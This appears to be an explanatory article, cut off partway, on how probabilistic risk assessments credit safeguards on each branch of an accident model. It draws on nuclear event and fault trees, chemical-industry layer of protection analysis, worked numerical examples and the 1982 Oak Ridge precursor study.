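# Accounting for safeguards on each branch of accident risk models

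## Event trees, fault trees and the meaning of credit

Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods for estimating how often a complicated system will have a serious accident and how much harm the accident will do. Engineers use it when accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting past ones. Nuclear regulators, chemical companies and offshore drillers use some version of it, and a few analysts now draw the same kinds of diagram for artificial intelligence deployments. The analyst starts from a plausible fault, such as a burst pipe or a stuck valve, and works out how likely it is that every safeguard meant to contain it also fails. A safeguard is any equipment, software, procedure or human action that can stop the accident or reduce its harm.

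Much of the work goes into deciding how far each safeguard should lower the risk estimate. Analysts call that reduction credit. A safeguard that fails one time in a hundred can lower the estimate by a factor of a hundred, so wrongly granting or withholding that credit can make the estimate wrong by the same factor.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The method took its standard form in the United States in the early 1970s. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose job included promoting nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. According to a short history by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method to prove this until the late 1960s. By 1971, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), NASA and the aircraft makers had developed fault-tree tools that could be used for this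 purpose on a reactor. The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed in 1972 to combine fault trees with more powerful computers and a growing stock of operating records, then add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures.

The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, after its report number. It took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. Rasmussen's team had to calculate the risk because they could not observe it. The country's roughly 50 commercial plants of the relevant kind had run for a total of about 200 reactor-years, and no reactor core had melted. The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

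Critics attacked the study so fiercely that the Commission disavowed its executive summary. The method stayed in use, partly because the NRC greatly expanded its research on such assessments after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. NRC's *Description of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* calls WASH-1400 the first full-scope use of the techniques. The team joined two diagrams, one that runs forward from a fault and one that runs backward from a failure.

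### Running forward: the event tree

The forward diagram begins with a fault or disturbance called the initiating event. BSEE's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (2016), a draft from the US regulator of offshore drilling safety, describes it as an upset to which people or equipment must respond. Analysts express its likelihood as a frequency, per year or per mission, because it can happen more than once.

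An event tree then follows the initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard. *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (NRC, 1975), an appendix to WASH-1400, builds one for a pipe break that drains a reactor's cooling water. The headings across the top, in roughly chronological order, are the pipe break and five jobs that the plant's safety systems must do: shut the reactor down, cool the core, clean radioactivity out of the air in the containment building, remove heat from that building, and keep the building intact. The line forks under each job, with success on the upper branch and failure on the lower. Each complete path from left to right is an accident sequence, a term the appendix uses even for paths that end harmlessly. Five forks give 2⁵, or 32, sequences.

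Many of those sequences make no physical sense, and the team spent much of its effort deleting them. In a later version of the same tree, they dropped the shutdown heading and split core cooling into an early phase, which injects water, and a late phase, which recirculates it. That again gave 32 paths. But if the early phase fails, the core melts whether or not the late phase works, so the tree doesn't need a fork for the late phase on that branch. Deletions like this left 12 paths. The team then added a thirteenth, with no forks, for loss of electric power, because none of the active safety systems can run without it.

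A tree therefore contains much engineering knowledge before anyone assigns any numbers. Where a fork is missing, the analyst has judged that earlier events on the branch make it unnecessary.

### Running backward: the fault tree

Every remaining fork in the event tree needs a failure probability, which usually isn't available. Plants have records of pumps and valves failing, but very few of a whole emergency cooling system failing when the crew needed it. Analysts therefore use a fault tree to estimate the probability. They start from the failure of the whole system and work back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, until they reach failures common enough to have statistics.

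NRC uses the loss of electric power to the safety systems as an example. Those systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch the alternating current on. Losing either one is enough to cause the failure, so the analyst connects the two losses with an OR gate and adds their probabilities as a close approximation. If each has a probability of 0.001, the probability of losing power is about 0.002. Alternating current can come from the outside grid or the plant's own diesel generators, so it is lost only if both supplies fail, and an AND gate connects those failures. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply.

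An analyst can use a finished fault tree to find its cut sets, which are combinations of basic failures that together cause the top failure. A cut set is minimal if every failure in it is needed to cause the top failure. The small power tree has two minimal cut sets, one containing only the loss of direct current and the other containing the loss of both the grid and the diesels. The trees in WASH-1400 included several thousand components for a representative accident sequence, and the team used minimal cut sets to find the few combinations that dominated the result.

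The join between the two diagrams is simple to state. Each system failure on the event tree becomes the top of a fault tree, and the analyst draws that fault tree for the conditions that hold on that branch. To get the whole accident sequence, the analyst connects the fault trees of all the systems that fail on it, plus the initiating event, with one large AND gate. If the same component turns up in two of the trees, the algebra shows it as a single failure that disables both systems. In the pressurized-water reactor that Rasmussen's team studied, one storage tank supplied water to high-pressure injection, low-pressure injection and the containment sprays. Three separate fault trees each include that tank, and an analyst who multiplied the three failure probabilities without combining the trees would in effect be assuming three tanks. (The search for shared causes went well beyond shared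 hardware, but this is the plainest case.)

### The conditional product

The frequency of an accident sequence follows from the ordinary rule for the probability of several things all happening. Write $f_I$ for the frequency of the initiating event $I$, and $X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n$ for what the safeguards do on the branch, in order, where each $X$ is either a success or a failure. Then

$$f_{\text{sequence}} = f_I \times P(X_1 \mid I) \times P(X_2 \mid I, X_1) \times \cdots \times P(X_n \mid I, X_1, \dots, X_{n-1}).$$

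The bar means "given". Each factor other than the frequency is the probability of one success or failure, given the initiating event and everything that has already happened on that branch. For a failure, this is the safeguard's conditional failure probability. The frequency is per year, and the probabilities have no units.

Two safeguards will do to show where the shortcut comes from. If both fail, the exact formula gives

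$$f_I \times P(A \mid I) \times P(B \mid I, A),$$

whereas someone who looks up each safeguard's general failure rate and multiplies will calculate

$$f_I \times P(A) \times P(B).$$

The two expressions agree if the initiating event does not affect how often $A$ fails, and neither the initiating event nor the failure of $A$ affects how often $B$ fails. Without this independence, they match only if an error at one fork happens to cancel an error at another.

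In the NRC report, Rasmussen's team warned that the form of the tree "does not imply independence among failure events". In its worked example, the team gave the same system a different failure probability in each sequence where it appeared, to allow for different dependencies. A deleted fork also fits the formula, as a conditional failure probability of one.

### A tank that overflows

Here is a small example. The numbers are illustrative and come from no real plant.

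A pump fills a tank, and an automatic level control stops the pump when the tank is full. The initiating event is a failure of the level control, which happens 0.1 times a year on average. Two safeguards remain. The first is a high-level alarm that prompts an operator to stop the pump; alarm and operator together fail with probability 0.1. If they fail, an automatic trip cuts the power to the pump, and the trip fails with probability 0.01. The event tree has three branches rather than four because the trip isn't needed when the operator has already stopped the pump.

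| Branch after the level control fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and operator succeed | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 | No overflow |
| Alarm and operator fail, trip succeeds | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.0099 | No overflow |
| Alarm and operator fail, trip fails | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | Overflow |

The estimate is 0.0001 overflows a year, or one in 10,000 years. The three frequencies add up to 0.1, as they must, because every failure of the level control has to end up on one of the branches. (The 0.9 and 0.99 are success terms, which many analysts round to one.)

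The 0.01 in the last row is questionable. The formula requires the probability that the trip fails given that the level control, the alarm and the operator have all failed. If someone got 0.01 by testing the trip alone under normal conditions, it is a different probability, and the two are equal only if the trip's failures are independent of the others.

Suppose that in 1,000 failures of the level control, the alarm and operator fail 100 times and the trip is out of order 10 times. If the two kinds of failure are independent, one of the ten trip failures should coincide with a missed alarm, which gives one overflow and the 0.0001 a year in the table. With the same totals, all ten could coincide with missed alarms, giving ten overflows and a frequency of 0.001 a year, or none could, giving no overflows. So the two overall failure rates, though perfectly accurate, are compatible with anything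 from zero to ten times the estimate, and only knowledge of how the failures occur together can narrow that range.

### What credit attaches to

Without safeguards, the tank would overflow 0.1 times a year. The alarm and operator together reduce that frequency by a factor of ten, and the trip reduces it by a further factor of a hundred. These factors are the safeguards' credits on the overflow branch.

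The last four words of that sentence matter, because the same safeguard can earn full credit on one branch and none on another. BSEE has a good case from offshore drilling. When fluid from the rock forces its way into a well, the crew may have to close a set of powerful rams that cut through whatever is in the hole and seal it. Some sections of drill pipe are too tough to cut. On the branch where such a section lies across the rams, the rams are certain to fail, and the analyst does not put a fork there at all. They may be in perfect order, and in the general records their failure rate may be low, but on that branch they earn nothing. (Analysts have rules for when a safeguard qualifies for credit, and those rules largely put this kind of reasoning into a checklist.)

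A safeguard can also matter most on a branch where another one worked. Zio, in *Event tree analysis*, a set of teaching slides from the Politecnico di Milano, follows a small crack in a reactor's cooling circuit with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁴. High-pressure injection fails with probability 2 × 10⁻³. If it works, low-pressure injection must still take over for long-term cooling, and that fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁴. If high-pressure injection fails, the operator must first open a relief valve to bring the pressure down, which goes wrong with probability 5 × 10⁻³, and low-pressure injection must then work as well. Multiplying out the three paths to core damage gives:

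- high-pressure injection works, low-pressure injection fails: about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷
- high-pressure injection fails, the operator does not open the valve: 5 × 10⁻⁹
- high-pressure injection fails, the valve opens, low-pressure injection fails: about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

About 98 percent of the core-damage frequency comes from the path where the first safeguard, high-pressure injection, worked, so an analyst who looked only at paths where it failed would miss nearly all of the frequency. Zio also gives low-pressure injection the same failure probability whether high-pressure injection works or fails. This assumption of independence would be wrong in a plant where both injection systems drew on one water tank.

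There are three ways to get this accounting wrong. Leaving out a safeguard that would have worked on the branch usually makes the estimated accident frequency too high. Counting one safeguard twice, perhaps under two names, usually makes it too low. Multiplying failure probabilities as if the safeguards failed independently, when they do not, also usually makes it too low, because a shared weakness tends to make them fail together. One model can contain all three errors, and they can offset one another, so a believable total is weak evidence that the branches are right.

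## How analysts decide whether a safeguard counts on a given branch

To check the credit on a branch, an analyst takes each safeguard in turn and works through five questions:

1. Can it physically stop this accident sequence?
2. Has it survived the initiating event and the failures so far?
3. Does it still have the power, cooling and signals it needs?
4. Is there time to use it?
5. Do procedures, training, tests and records justify the failure probability claimed for it?

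If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, the analyst normally gives the safeguard no credit on that branch, as with the rams that couldn't cut the toughest drill pipe. The analyst has to ask the questions again at the next branch point.

### What the safeguard has to achieve

The success criterion is the minimum performance that counts as working, and it has to be specific. In 1983 the American Nuclear Society and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers oversaw an early reference work on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the *PRA Procedures Guide*. The guide calls for stating the criterion in terms of hardware, as the number of pumps, flow paths or power supplies required, along with a flow rate and a response time.

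One table covers a large pipe break in a boiling-water reactor. To stop the nuclear reaction, the plant pushes control rods into the core. The attempt counts as a success even if up to 30 rods don't go all the way in, provided they are scattered through the core. If they are next to one another, the limit is five.

The same table lists separate criteria for cooling. After a large steam break, four low-pressure injection pumps are enough by themselves. After a water-pipe break on the discharge side, every acceptable combination includes at least one loop of a different system, the core spray, so the four pumps get no credit without it, even if they all work perfectly.

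Engineers get these figures by calculating temperatures, pressures and flows during the accident. If a pump system must deliver a certain flow to keep the core covered, that flow becomes the criterion for that sequence, though another sequence may need a higher flow.

### What has already happened on the branch

An initiating event can both create the need for a safeguard and disable it. At many nuclear plants, losing the outside grid also disables the normal route for removing heat, which runs through the turbine's condenser. An analyst therefore can't count that route as a safeguard on a branch that begins with the grid failing.

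Chemical companies reason the same way in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified method that multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each independent protection layer. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the scenario without relying on the equipment that failed at the start or on another credited layer. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a 2018 note from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, gives two simple cases. A safeguard gets no credit if it needs action from the same operator whose mistake started the accident, or if it runs on a utility, such as electricity, whose loss started the accident.

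Earlier failures can also raise the amount of equipment that counts as enough. NRC's 1983 guide has an example in which the turbine of a nuclear plant stops and pressure rises in the reactor's cooling circuit. If the reactor shuts down as it should, one relief valve out of three can handle the pressure. If it doesn't, the plant may need two valves or all three. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each valve fails to open with probability 0.01 and that the valves fail independently. The chance that too few open is then:

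- one in a million if one valve is enough
- about 3 in 10,000 if the plant needs two
- about 3 in 100 if it needs all three

The valves are the same in each case, but an analyst who used the first figure for the branch where the reactor fails to shut down would be wrong by a factor of about 300, or about 30,000.

Many safeguards also depend on support systems, such as electric power or cooling water, that don't stop the accident directly. Analysts list the support systems each safeguard needs and trace which ones earlier failures have disabled. They need to repeat this check in a long accident. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's own analysts, calls for repeated checks during a power failure because the available support changes as the accident continues.

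### Time to act

A safeguard gets no credit if it would act too late. Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides from another consultancy, allows credit for an operator's response to an alarm only if the operator has about 20 minutes before conditions become dangerous. The plant also needs an alarm that alerts the operator (a reading on a dial isn't enough), someone always on duty where it sounds, and a procedure and training for responding to it.

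Twenty minutes is a rule of thumb. Nuclear analysts calculate the deadline for each sequence, and it can change. According to NRC's handbook, at one common type of Westinghouse reactor, a steam-driven pump that runs for two hours after a total power failure and then breaks down can double the time before the core uncovers. The analyst must still count the pump as failed, but the crew has longer to restore another safeguard, which may therefore get more credit.

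### Evidence for the number

A safeguard that passes the physical tests still needs a justified failure probability. For a human action, the NRC expects a procedure, training, a cue that tells the crew to act, and enough people to do the job. Its analysts should generally give no credit if any of these is missing. They can make an exception for a simple job that any trained worker could do without written instructions, but they must document the reason.

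In LOPA, a layer must be auditable, which means the company can test it and check the records to confirm that it performs as claimed. Kenexis also requires each layer to cut the accident frequency by a factor of at least ten. Training and preventive maintenance don't qualify as layers. They can make an operator or a valve more reliable, so analysts count that benefit in the failure probability of the operator or valve.

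Whether a safeguard gets credit can determine whether a company needs to add another, as Kenexis's worked example shows. A faulty control loop over-pressurizes a distillation column about 0.1 times a year. Kenexis lists an automatic interlock and an operator response but gives both zero credit. It credits a pressure relief valve with a factor of 100, so the estimate is 10⁻³ explosions a year. The target is 10⁻⁵, so the company needs another safeguard that cuts the frequency by a factor of 100. If the interlock and the operator response had each received the usual factor of ten, the estimate would have met the target exactly.

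### Two sets of written rules

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish the main US standard for nuclear risk assessments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses the 2009 edition, with exceptions, in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200. The NRC's web page *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* also cites this revision. The guide describes one acceptable approach, and plant owners may use another if they can justify it.

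The nuclear and chemical rules cover much the same ground:

| Question | Nuclear risk assessment | Layer of protection analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Can it stop the sequence? | Success criteria come from best-estimate engineering analysis of the actual plant | The layer must be effective: it prevents the harm when it functions as designed |
| Has it survived so far? | The model includes dependencies on the initiating event and on other systems | The layer must be independent of the initiating event and of every credited layer |
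| Does it have its support? | The model includes support systems and abnormal surroundings, such as heat or flooding | A utility that failed at the start rules the layer out |
| Is there time? | The analyst defines each sequence by its hardware, operator actions and timing | The layer must respond within the time the scenario allows |
| Is the number justified? | Data from the plant and the industry, with outside experts reviewing the model | The layer must be auditable through tests, maintenance and records |

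The standard sets separate requirements for human actions under the code HR-H, which NRC summarizes in its handbook. Before crediting an action that restores failed equipment, the analyst must show that the action is plausible and feasible in the scenario being analyzed (HR-H). The analyst must then consider procedures, training, cues and staffing (HR-H2), and any dependence on other human errors in the sequence (HR-H3).

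When a safeguard is only partly independent, a nuclear analyst keeps it in the model and raises its conditional failure probability. In LOPA, by contrast, when one cause can disable two layers, the analyst credits only one, as Primatech explains. That can be the less reliable of the two or the one that has to act first.

In the overflowing tank example, the level control failed 0.1 times a year, the alarm and operator failed with probability 0.1, and the automatic trip failed with probability 0.01. Suppose some shared weakness makes the trip fail with probability 0.1 whenever the alarm and operator have failed. The nuclear method gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001 overflows a year. LOPA gives no credit to the trip, so its result is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 a year. Multiplying the original figures gives 0.0001 a year.

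LOPA's estimate is ten times too high here, but the analyst didn't need the conditional probability of 0.1, usually the hardest number to find. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a quick method that works in factors of ten, but it is a poor one for a nuclear study, where the aim is to find which accidents contribute most to the risk.

### A station blackout, branch by branch

A station blackout happens when a nuclear plant loses the outside grid and its emergency diesel generators also fail, leaving no alternating current for the safety equipment. The reactor has shut down by then, but the fuel keeps producing heat. In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water from the core passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water that pumps must keep topping up. Electric motors drive some of these pumps, and a steam turbine drives another.

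The table below simplifies a typical plant of this kind. Details such as battery life vary from one plant to another.

| Branch | Safeguard | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid lost, diesels running | Motor-driven pumps | Count | The diesels supply their power |
| Grid lost, diesels failed | Motor-driven pumps | No credit | They have no alternating current |
| Grid lost, diesels failed | Turbine-driven pump | Counts | Steam turns it, and the batteries still power its controls |
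| Blackout, with water leaking from the reactor circuit | Turbine-driven pump | Not enough alone | It fills the steam generators and can't replace water lost from the reactor |
| Blackout, turbine-driven pump fails at once | Restored grid power | Counts if it arrives very soon | The core will uncover early |
| Blackout, turbine-driven pump runs | Restored grid power | Counts if it arrives while the batteries last | The pump has bought several hours |
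| Grid power back in time | Motor-driven pumps | Count again | They have power, though they can still fail for other reasons |
| Batteries empty | Turbine-driven pump | No credit without proof that the crew can run it by hand | Its controls and instruments have no power |
| Batteries empty | Restored grid power | Usually no credit | The breakers that reconnect it typically need battery power |
| Early in the blackout | Repair of a diesel | Some credit, for one diesel | Industry records give repair times, and the crew would work on the easier repair |
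| Crew has declared a long blackout | Repair of a diesel | Usually no credit | A minimum crew has moved on to setting up portable emergency equipment |

The motor-driven pumps appear three times after the diesels either start or fail to start, first with power, then without it, and then with it again. The pumps themselves are in the same condition each time, but analysts credit them only when they have power.

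The chance that grid power returns in time also depends on why it was lost. NRC keeps separate event trees for losses caused by faults in the plant, faults in its switchyard, faults on the wider grid, and severe weather. Each type of loss has its own frequency and chance of recovery.

The row about empty batteries is easy to get wrong because the grid may be live again outside the fence while the plant cannot close the breakers that would connect it. NRC reports that most of its own plant models still give credit for grid power that returns after the batteries have run out. It tells analysts to remove that credit unless the crew has another way to close the breakers, with matching procedures and training. Crews can make the batteries last longer by disconnecting equipment, which keeps the turbine-driven pump running. At some plants, though, that equipment includes switchyard breakers needed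 to restore grid power, so disconnecting it can increase the credit for the pump but reduce the credit for grid recovery.

Some illustrative numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose blackouts occur 3 × 10⁻⁴ times a year and the turbine-driven pump fails at the start with probability 0.05. If it fails, the core uncovers after one hour. If it works, it runs until the batteries are empty at eight hours, and the core uncovers at twelve. The probability that the grid is still down is 0.5 after one hour, 0.1 after eight and 0.05 after twelve. Ignoring diesel repair and every other source of help, the frequency of core damage is

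$$(3 \times 10^{-4} \times 0.05 \times 0.5) + (3 \times 10^{-4} \times 0.95 \times 0.1) = 3.6 \times 10^{-5} \text{ a year.}$$

An analyst who assumed that grid power could help until the core uncovered would replace the 0.1 with 0.05 and get about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. This would cut the estimated risk by 40 percent by crediting power that the plant can't use.

### Which branches to delete

Analysts call the deletion of unnecessary forks pruning, and NRC's 1983 guide has a test for it. An analyst may remove a fork if the answer to each of these questions is no:

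- Does the system's success or failure change the outcome?
- Does the system contribute to a safety function in this situation?
- Does its operation affect whether other systems work, or whether the plant needs them?

The guide applies this to a pipe break in an imaginary reactor with four safeguards: shutdown, cooling pump A, cooling pump B and long-term heat removal. Either pump can cool the core. If every path forked at all four safeguards, the tree would have 16 sequences. If shutdown fails, the analyst assumes damage and stops. If pump A works, the tree has no fork for pump B, and if both pumps fail, it has none for heat removal, because the core is already damaged. Six sequences remain, and four end in damage.

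Analysts delete a fork when a safeguard can't work, or when the outcome is the same whether it works or fails. In a blackout, the motor-driven pumps can't work because they have no electricity. If an analyst kept the fork and gave the pumps an ordinary failure probability of 0.01, the model would assign 99 percent of the blackout's frequency to a path where pumps without electricity cool the reactor. In the imaginary reactor, pump B could work or fail after pump A has worked, but the outcome is the same either way. The two probabilities add up to one, so merging the branches doesn't change the outcome's total frequency.

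Whether a safeguard changes the outcome depends on what the study measures. Once both pumps have failed, heat removal makes no difference to a study that only counts damaged cores. But it could greatly affect how much radioactive material escapes, so a study that estimates the release may need to restore the fork for heat removal.

Pruning can also go too far when an analyst carries it from one accident to another. In his lecture notes *Event Tree Analysis*, Ragheb (2013) reduces a tree for a pipe break from 16 branches to six. For example, he removes the later forks after a station blackout on the grounds that no other safety system can operate without power from inside or outside the plant. This is a fair simplification for a large pipe break, since a turbine-driven pump can't replace the water pouring out of the reactor. In a blackout with the pipes intact, the same deletion would leave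 out a pump that may be cooling the core.

### Large event trees and large fault trees

Some analysts put this information about power supplies and earlier failures in the event tree, and others put it in the fault trees.

In the large-event-tree style, support systems such as electric power have their own forks, usually near the start of the tree. Each branch then has a known support state, with both power supplies working, one working, or neither. The analyst uses a fairly small fault tree to calculate each safeguard's failure probability for each state. The 1983 guide calls this the method of event trees with boundary conditions.

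The other style keeps the event tree small, with forks only for the safeguards that act on the accident directly. The analyst puts the power supplies in the fault trees, which become large, and links these trees with an AND gate to calculate each sequence.

Consider a plant with two safety systems, cooling and sprays. Each has two pumps, one on each of two power supplies, and either pump is enough. A power supply fails with probability 0.01 and a pump with probability 0.02, and apart from the shared supplies all failures are independent. (Again, the numbers are only an illustration.) The large-event-tree calculation looks like this:

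| Power supplies working | Probability of this state | Cooling fails | Cooling and sprays both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9801 | 0.0004 | 0.00000016 |
| One | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Neither | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each row by the probability of its state and adding the rows gives 0.00089 for the failure of cooling and 0.000108 for the failure of both systems. Linked fault trees give the same results. In them, "both power supplies fail" is a single cut set that disables everything, and its probability of 0.0001 makes up nearly all of the 0.000108. Calculating 0.00089 for each system and multiplying the two figures would give less than one in a million, which is more than 100 times too low.

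An analyst who puts in the same information will get the same answer with any style, but the choice of style affects which mistakes are easy to make.

A large event tree shows the state of the plant explicitly, so a reviewer can follow one branch and see why each safeguard has its probability. But the number of states doubles with every support system. Ten systems that can each work or fail give 1,024 combinations before any safeguards are added, so analysts have to merge branches to keep the tree usable. They can then overlook a shared part that has no fork of its own, such as a valve that appears in two of the small fault trees, because they calculate those trees separately. NRC's 1983 guide addresses this with a rule that a failure should keep its own heading if it significantly changes conditions for two or more later systems.

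Linked fault trees account for a shared part, like the single water tank in Rasmussen's study, only if the modellers enter it under the same name everywhere. If two people give the same breaker different names, the software treats it as two breakers. The small event tree also shows a reviewer little about what each safeguard depends on.

Changes in the success criterion are even harder to spot. In the relief-valve example, a failed shutdown raises the number of valves the plant needs, and a search for shared parts won't reveal that. The analyst has to notice the change and attach a different fault tree to that branch.

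### Realistic or conservative credit

Analysts can apply the tests and still disagree about whether to count equipment and actions outside the official safety systems. For example, a plant's ordinary pumps could help in an emergency, and crews can make repairs or improvise.

The case for counting such help is that a risk estimate should describe what would really happen. In its 2020 guide, the NRC wants models to include equipment, safety-related or not, that is "reasonably expected to be used" against the accident. Too much caution can also distort the results. The 1983 guide warns that an unrealistically strict success criterion could determine the results of a whole sequence, or even a whole study. The owner might then spend money on an accident that looks important only because the analyst assumed the worst.

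For example, NRC's current models of a blackout at a pressurized-water reactor require the crew to pump extra water into the reactor before the sequence can end safely, partly because the seals on the main coolant pumps leak. Some plants now have seals that leak less than a gallon a minute, and the requirement could be too strict for them, according to the handbook. An analyst can relax it after checking the cooling over the model's 24 hours and verifying that the reactor will stay shut down without the extra water.

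Repairs call for the most caution. NRC distinguishes repair from recovery, which means getting a function back without mending the fault, for example by turning a valve with its hand wheel after its motor has failed. Analysts can study a recovery action in advance because they know what the crew would have to do, but they don't know what will be broken when a repair is needed. NRC therefore tells them to estimate the chance of a repair from records of real repairs, not with the methods they use for other human actions. Most models leave out repairs other than those to diesels and the grid because there is usually too little time, the emergency procedures don't cover the job, spare parts may be missing, and procedures generally send the crew to alternative equipment first. Replacing a fuse can be an exception, since it is quick, spares are normally at hand, and some fire procedures call for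 it.

Even good records may not fit the branch. NRC's models credit diesel repair as late as 24 and 72 hours into a blackout, based on industry data. But at most plants, a crew of the minimum size would have stopped working on the diesels once it had declared a long blackout, so the repair times in the data would not apply there, however accurate they are.

I think the handbook's examples support neither strictness nor generosity as a general policy, because the same family of models is too strict about the seals and too generous about the diesels.

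How the estimate will be used matters more. If a deliberately pessimistic calculation still gives a low risk, the owner can stop the analysis there. Comparisons need more care, because crediting safeguards on only one side can mislead.

Suppose an inspector finds a faulty pump, and the regulator wants to know how much the fault raised the risk. If the analyst counts an ordinary backup pump in the calculations both with and without the fault, the estimated risk rises from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, an increase of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the analyst leaves the backup out of the calculation without the fault, and that estimate is therefore 2 × 10⁻⁵, the increase is only 1 × 10⁻⁵, half its proper size. The NRC therefore tells its analysts to count such a backup in both calculations, unless it could help only when the fault is present.

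## What happens when working safeguards are left out

Leaving a working safeguard out of a branch has the same effect as assuming that it always fails there. The estimated accident frequency comes out too high, sometimes only slightly and sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. (Leaving out success terms also makes an estimate too high, but that is a separate error.)

### The size of the error

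Let $q$ be the safeguard's conditional failure probability. The correct frequency of the accident sequence includes $q$ as a factor. An analyst who omits the safeguard replaces $q$ with 1 and so overestimates the frequency by a factor of $1/q$. If the safeguard fails one time in 20, the estimate is 20 times the correct frequency.

The total risk rises by less than that, because the other sequences stay the same. Let $R$ be the true total frequency and $s$ the sequence's true share of it. The sequence really contributes $sR$ but appears to contribute $sR/q$, so the estimated total is

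$$R - sR + \frac{sR}{q} = R\left[1 + s\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)\right].$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$, the factor in brackets is 1 + 0.2 × 19, or 4.8. Leaving one safeguard out of a sequence that makes up a fifth of the risk makes the whole estimate nearly five times too high.

In the overflowing tank example, only one sequence ends in an overflow, so $s$ is 1. Leaving out the automatic trip, which fails with probability 0.01, raises the estimate by a factor of 100, from 0.0001 to 0.01 overflows a year. Leaving out the alarm and operator instead raises it by a factor of ten.

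Leaving a working safeguard out of the model can substantially overstate the total risk, even when the accident sequence it protects against contributes little. Suppose a sequence accounts for a thousandth of the total risk and its safeguard fails one time in a thousand. Omitting the safeguard multiplies the sequence's estimated risk by a thousand, which roughly doubles the total. This is easy to overlook, since a sequence's contribution is often small precisely because its safeguard is excellent.

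The formula uses the true share, but someone checking a finished model has only the inflated share from the model, $s'$. The true total is the estimated total times $1 - s'(1 - q)$. In the example above, the sequence appears to make up 83 percent of the risk, so the multiplier is 1 − 0.833 × 0.95, or about 0.21, which undoes the factor of 4.8.

Giving a safeguard too little credit overstates the risk, just as giving it none does. If the analyst uses a failure probability of 0.5 where the right one is 0.05, the estimate for the sequence is ten times too high. If the safeguard couldn't have worked on that branch, $q$ is already 1 and leaving it out changes nothing, which is why the qualification tests have to come first.

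### The Oak Ridge precursor study

The best-documented argument about omitted safeguards began with a 1982 report by Minarick and Kukielka, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. In 1978, a group led by Harold Lewis had reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* for the NRC and recommended making more use of what had happened at nuclear plants. Oak Ridge National Laboratory took up the idea, and its subcontractor, Science Applications, Inc. (SAI), did most of the technical work for the report.

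A precursor here is an event that could have been part of a chain leading to severe core damage. It might be a fault that started such a chain, or a safety system that wouldn't have worked if a fault had occurred.

Plant owners report to the NRC when certain safety equipment fails or something unusual happens. Minarick and Kukielka's team screened summaries of about 19,400 such reports from 1969 to 1979 and picked 529 for detailed review. The team classed 169 of these as precursors because at least one needed safety function had failed, two or more had degraded, or an unusual initiating event had occurred.

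The team then placed each precursor on an event tree and estimated how likely severe core damage had been, given what had already gone wrong. In some cases, they had to imagine an accident. In February 1973, for example, workers testing valves at the Maine Yankee plant after an ice storm found that ice was stopping two of them from opening properly. The valves supplied water to pumps that would have been needed after a small leak from the reactor. No leak had occurred, so the team estimated how long the valves had been out of action and considered what would have happened if there had been a leak.

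The analysts also had to decide how much credit to give for quick repairs to failed equipment. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) describes their rule. They counted a failure as a tenth of a failure if the crew could easily correct it from the control room, as half if someone could fix it at the equipment itself, and in full if a quick repair wasn't possible.

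Fifty-two precursors had a conditional probability of severe core damage of about one in a thousand or more. Dividing the sum of these probabilities by the 432 reactor-years of operation gave an upper estimate of 0.0045 severe core damage events per reactor-year. A rough correction for counting some events more than once gave a lower estimate of 0.0017.

These were startling numbers. The *Reactor Safety Study* had put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and even the lower Oak Ridge figure was more than 30 times higher. (Severe core damage is a somewhat broader category than a core melt, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

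In the report's foreword, Robert Bernero of the NRC noted that most of the event trees were generic and might miss differences between plants, and that the credit for repairs was based on engineering judgment. In the preface, William Cottrell of Oak Ridge wrote that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### The industry's thirtyfold objection

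The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US plant owners set up after the Three Mile Island accident, had a team check the work. In September 1982 it concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high.

Leaving out safeguards may be only part of the reason for this. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (1983), Robert Minogue, then the NRC's director of research, lists several differences between the two calculations, and only some of them concern omission.

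- INPO said that the generic event trees didn't adequately represent the plants' actual equipment.
- It said that Oak Ridge gave operators too little credit for improvising and coping with failures.
- It rejected some of the precursors as irrelevant.
- It extended the operating experience into 1982 without adding precursors from the extra years.
- It allowed for the expected benefit of changes made after Three Mile Island and other accidents.

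The first two complaints are about uncredited safeguards, while the third is about which events belong in the list. At the Davis-Besse plant, for instance, auxiliary feedwater pumps started but lost speed control during a test, and INPO argued that the plant hadn't lost the function at all.

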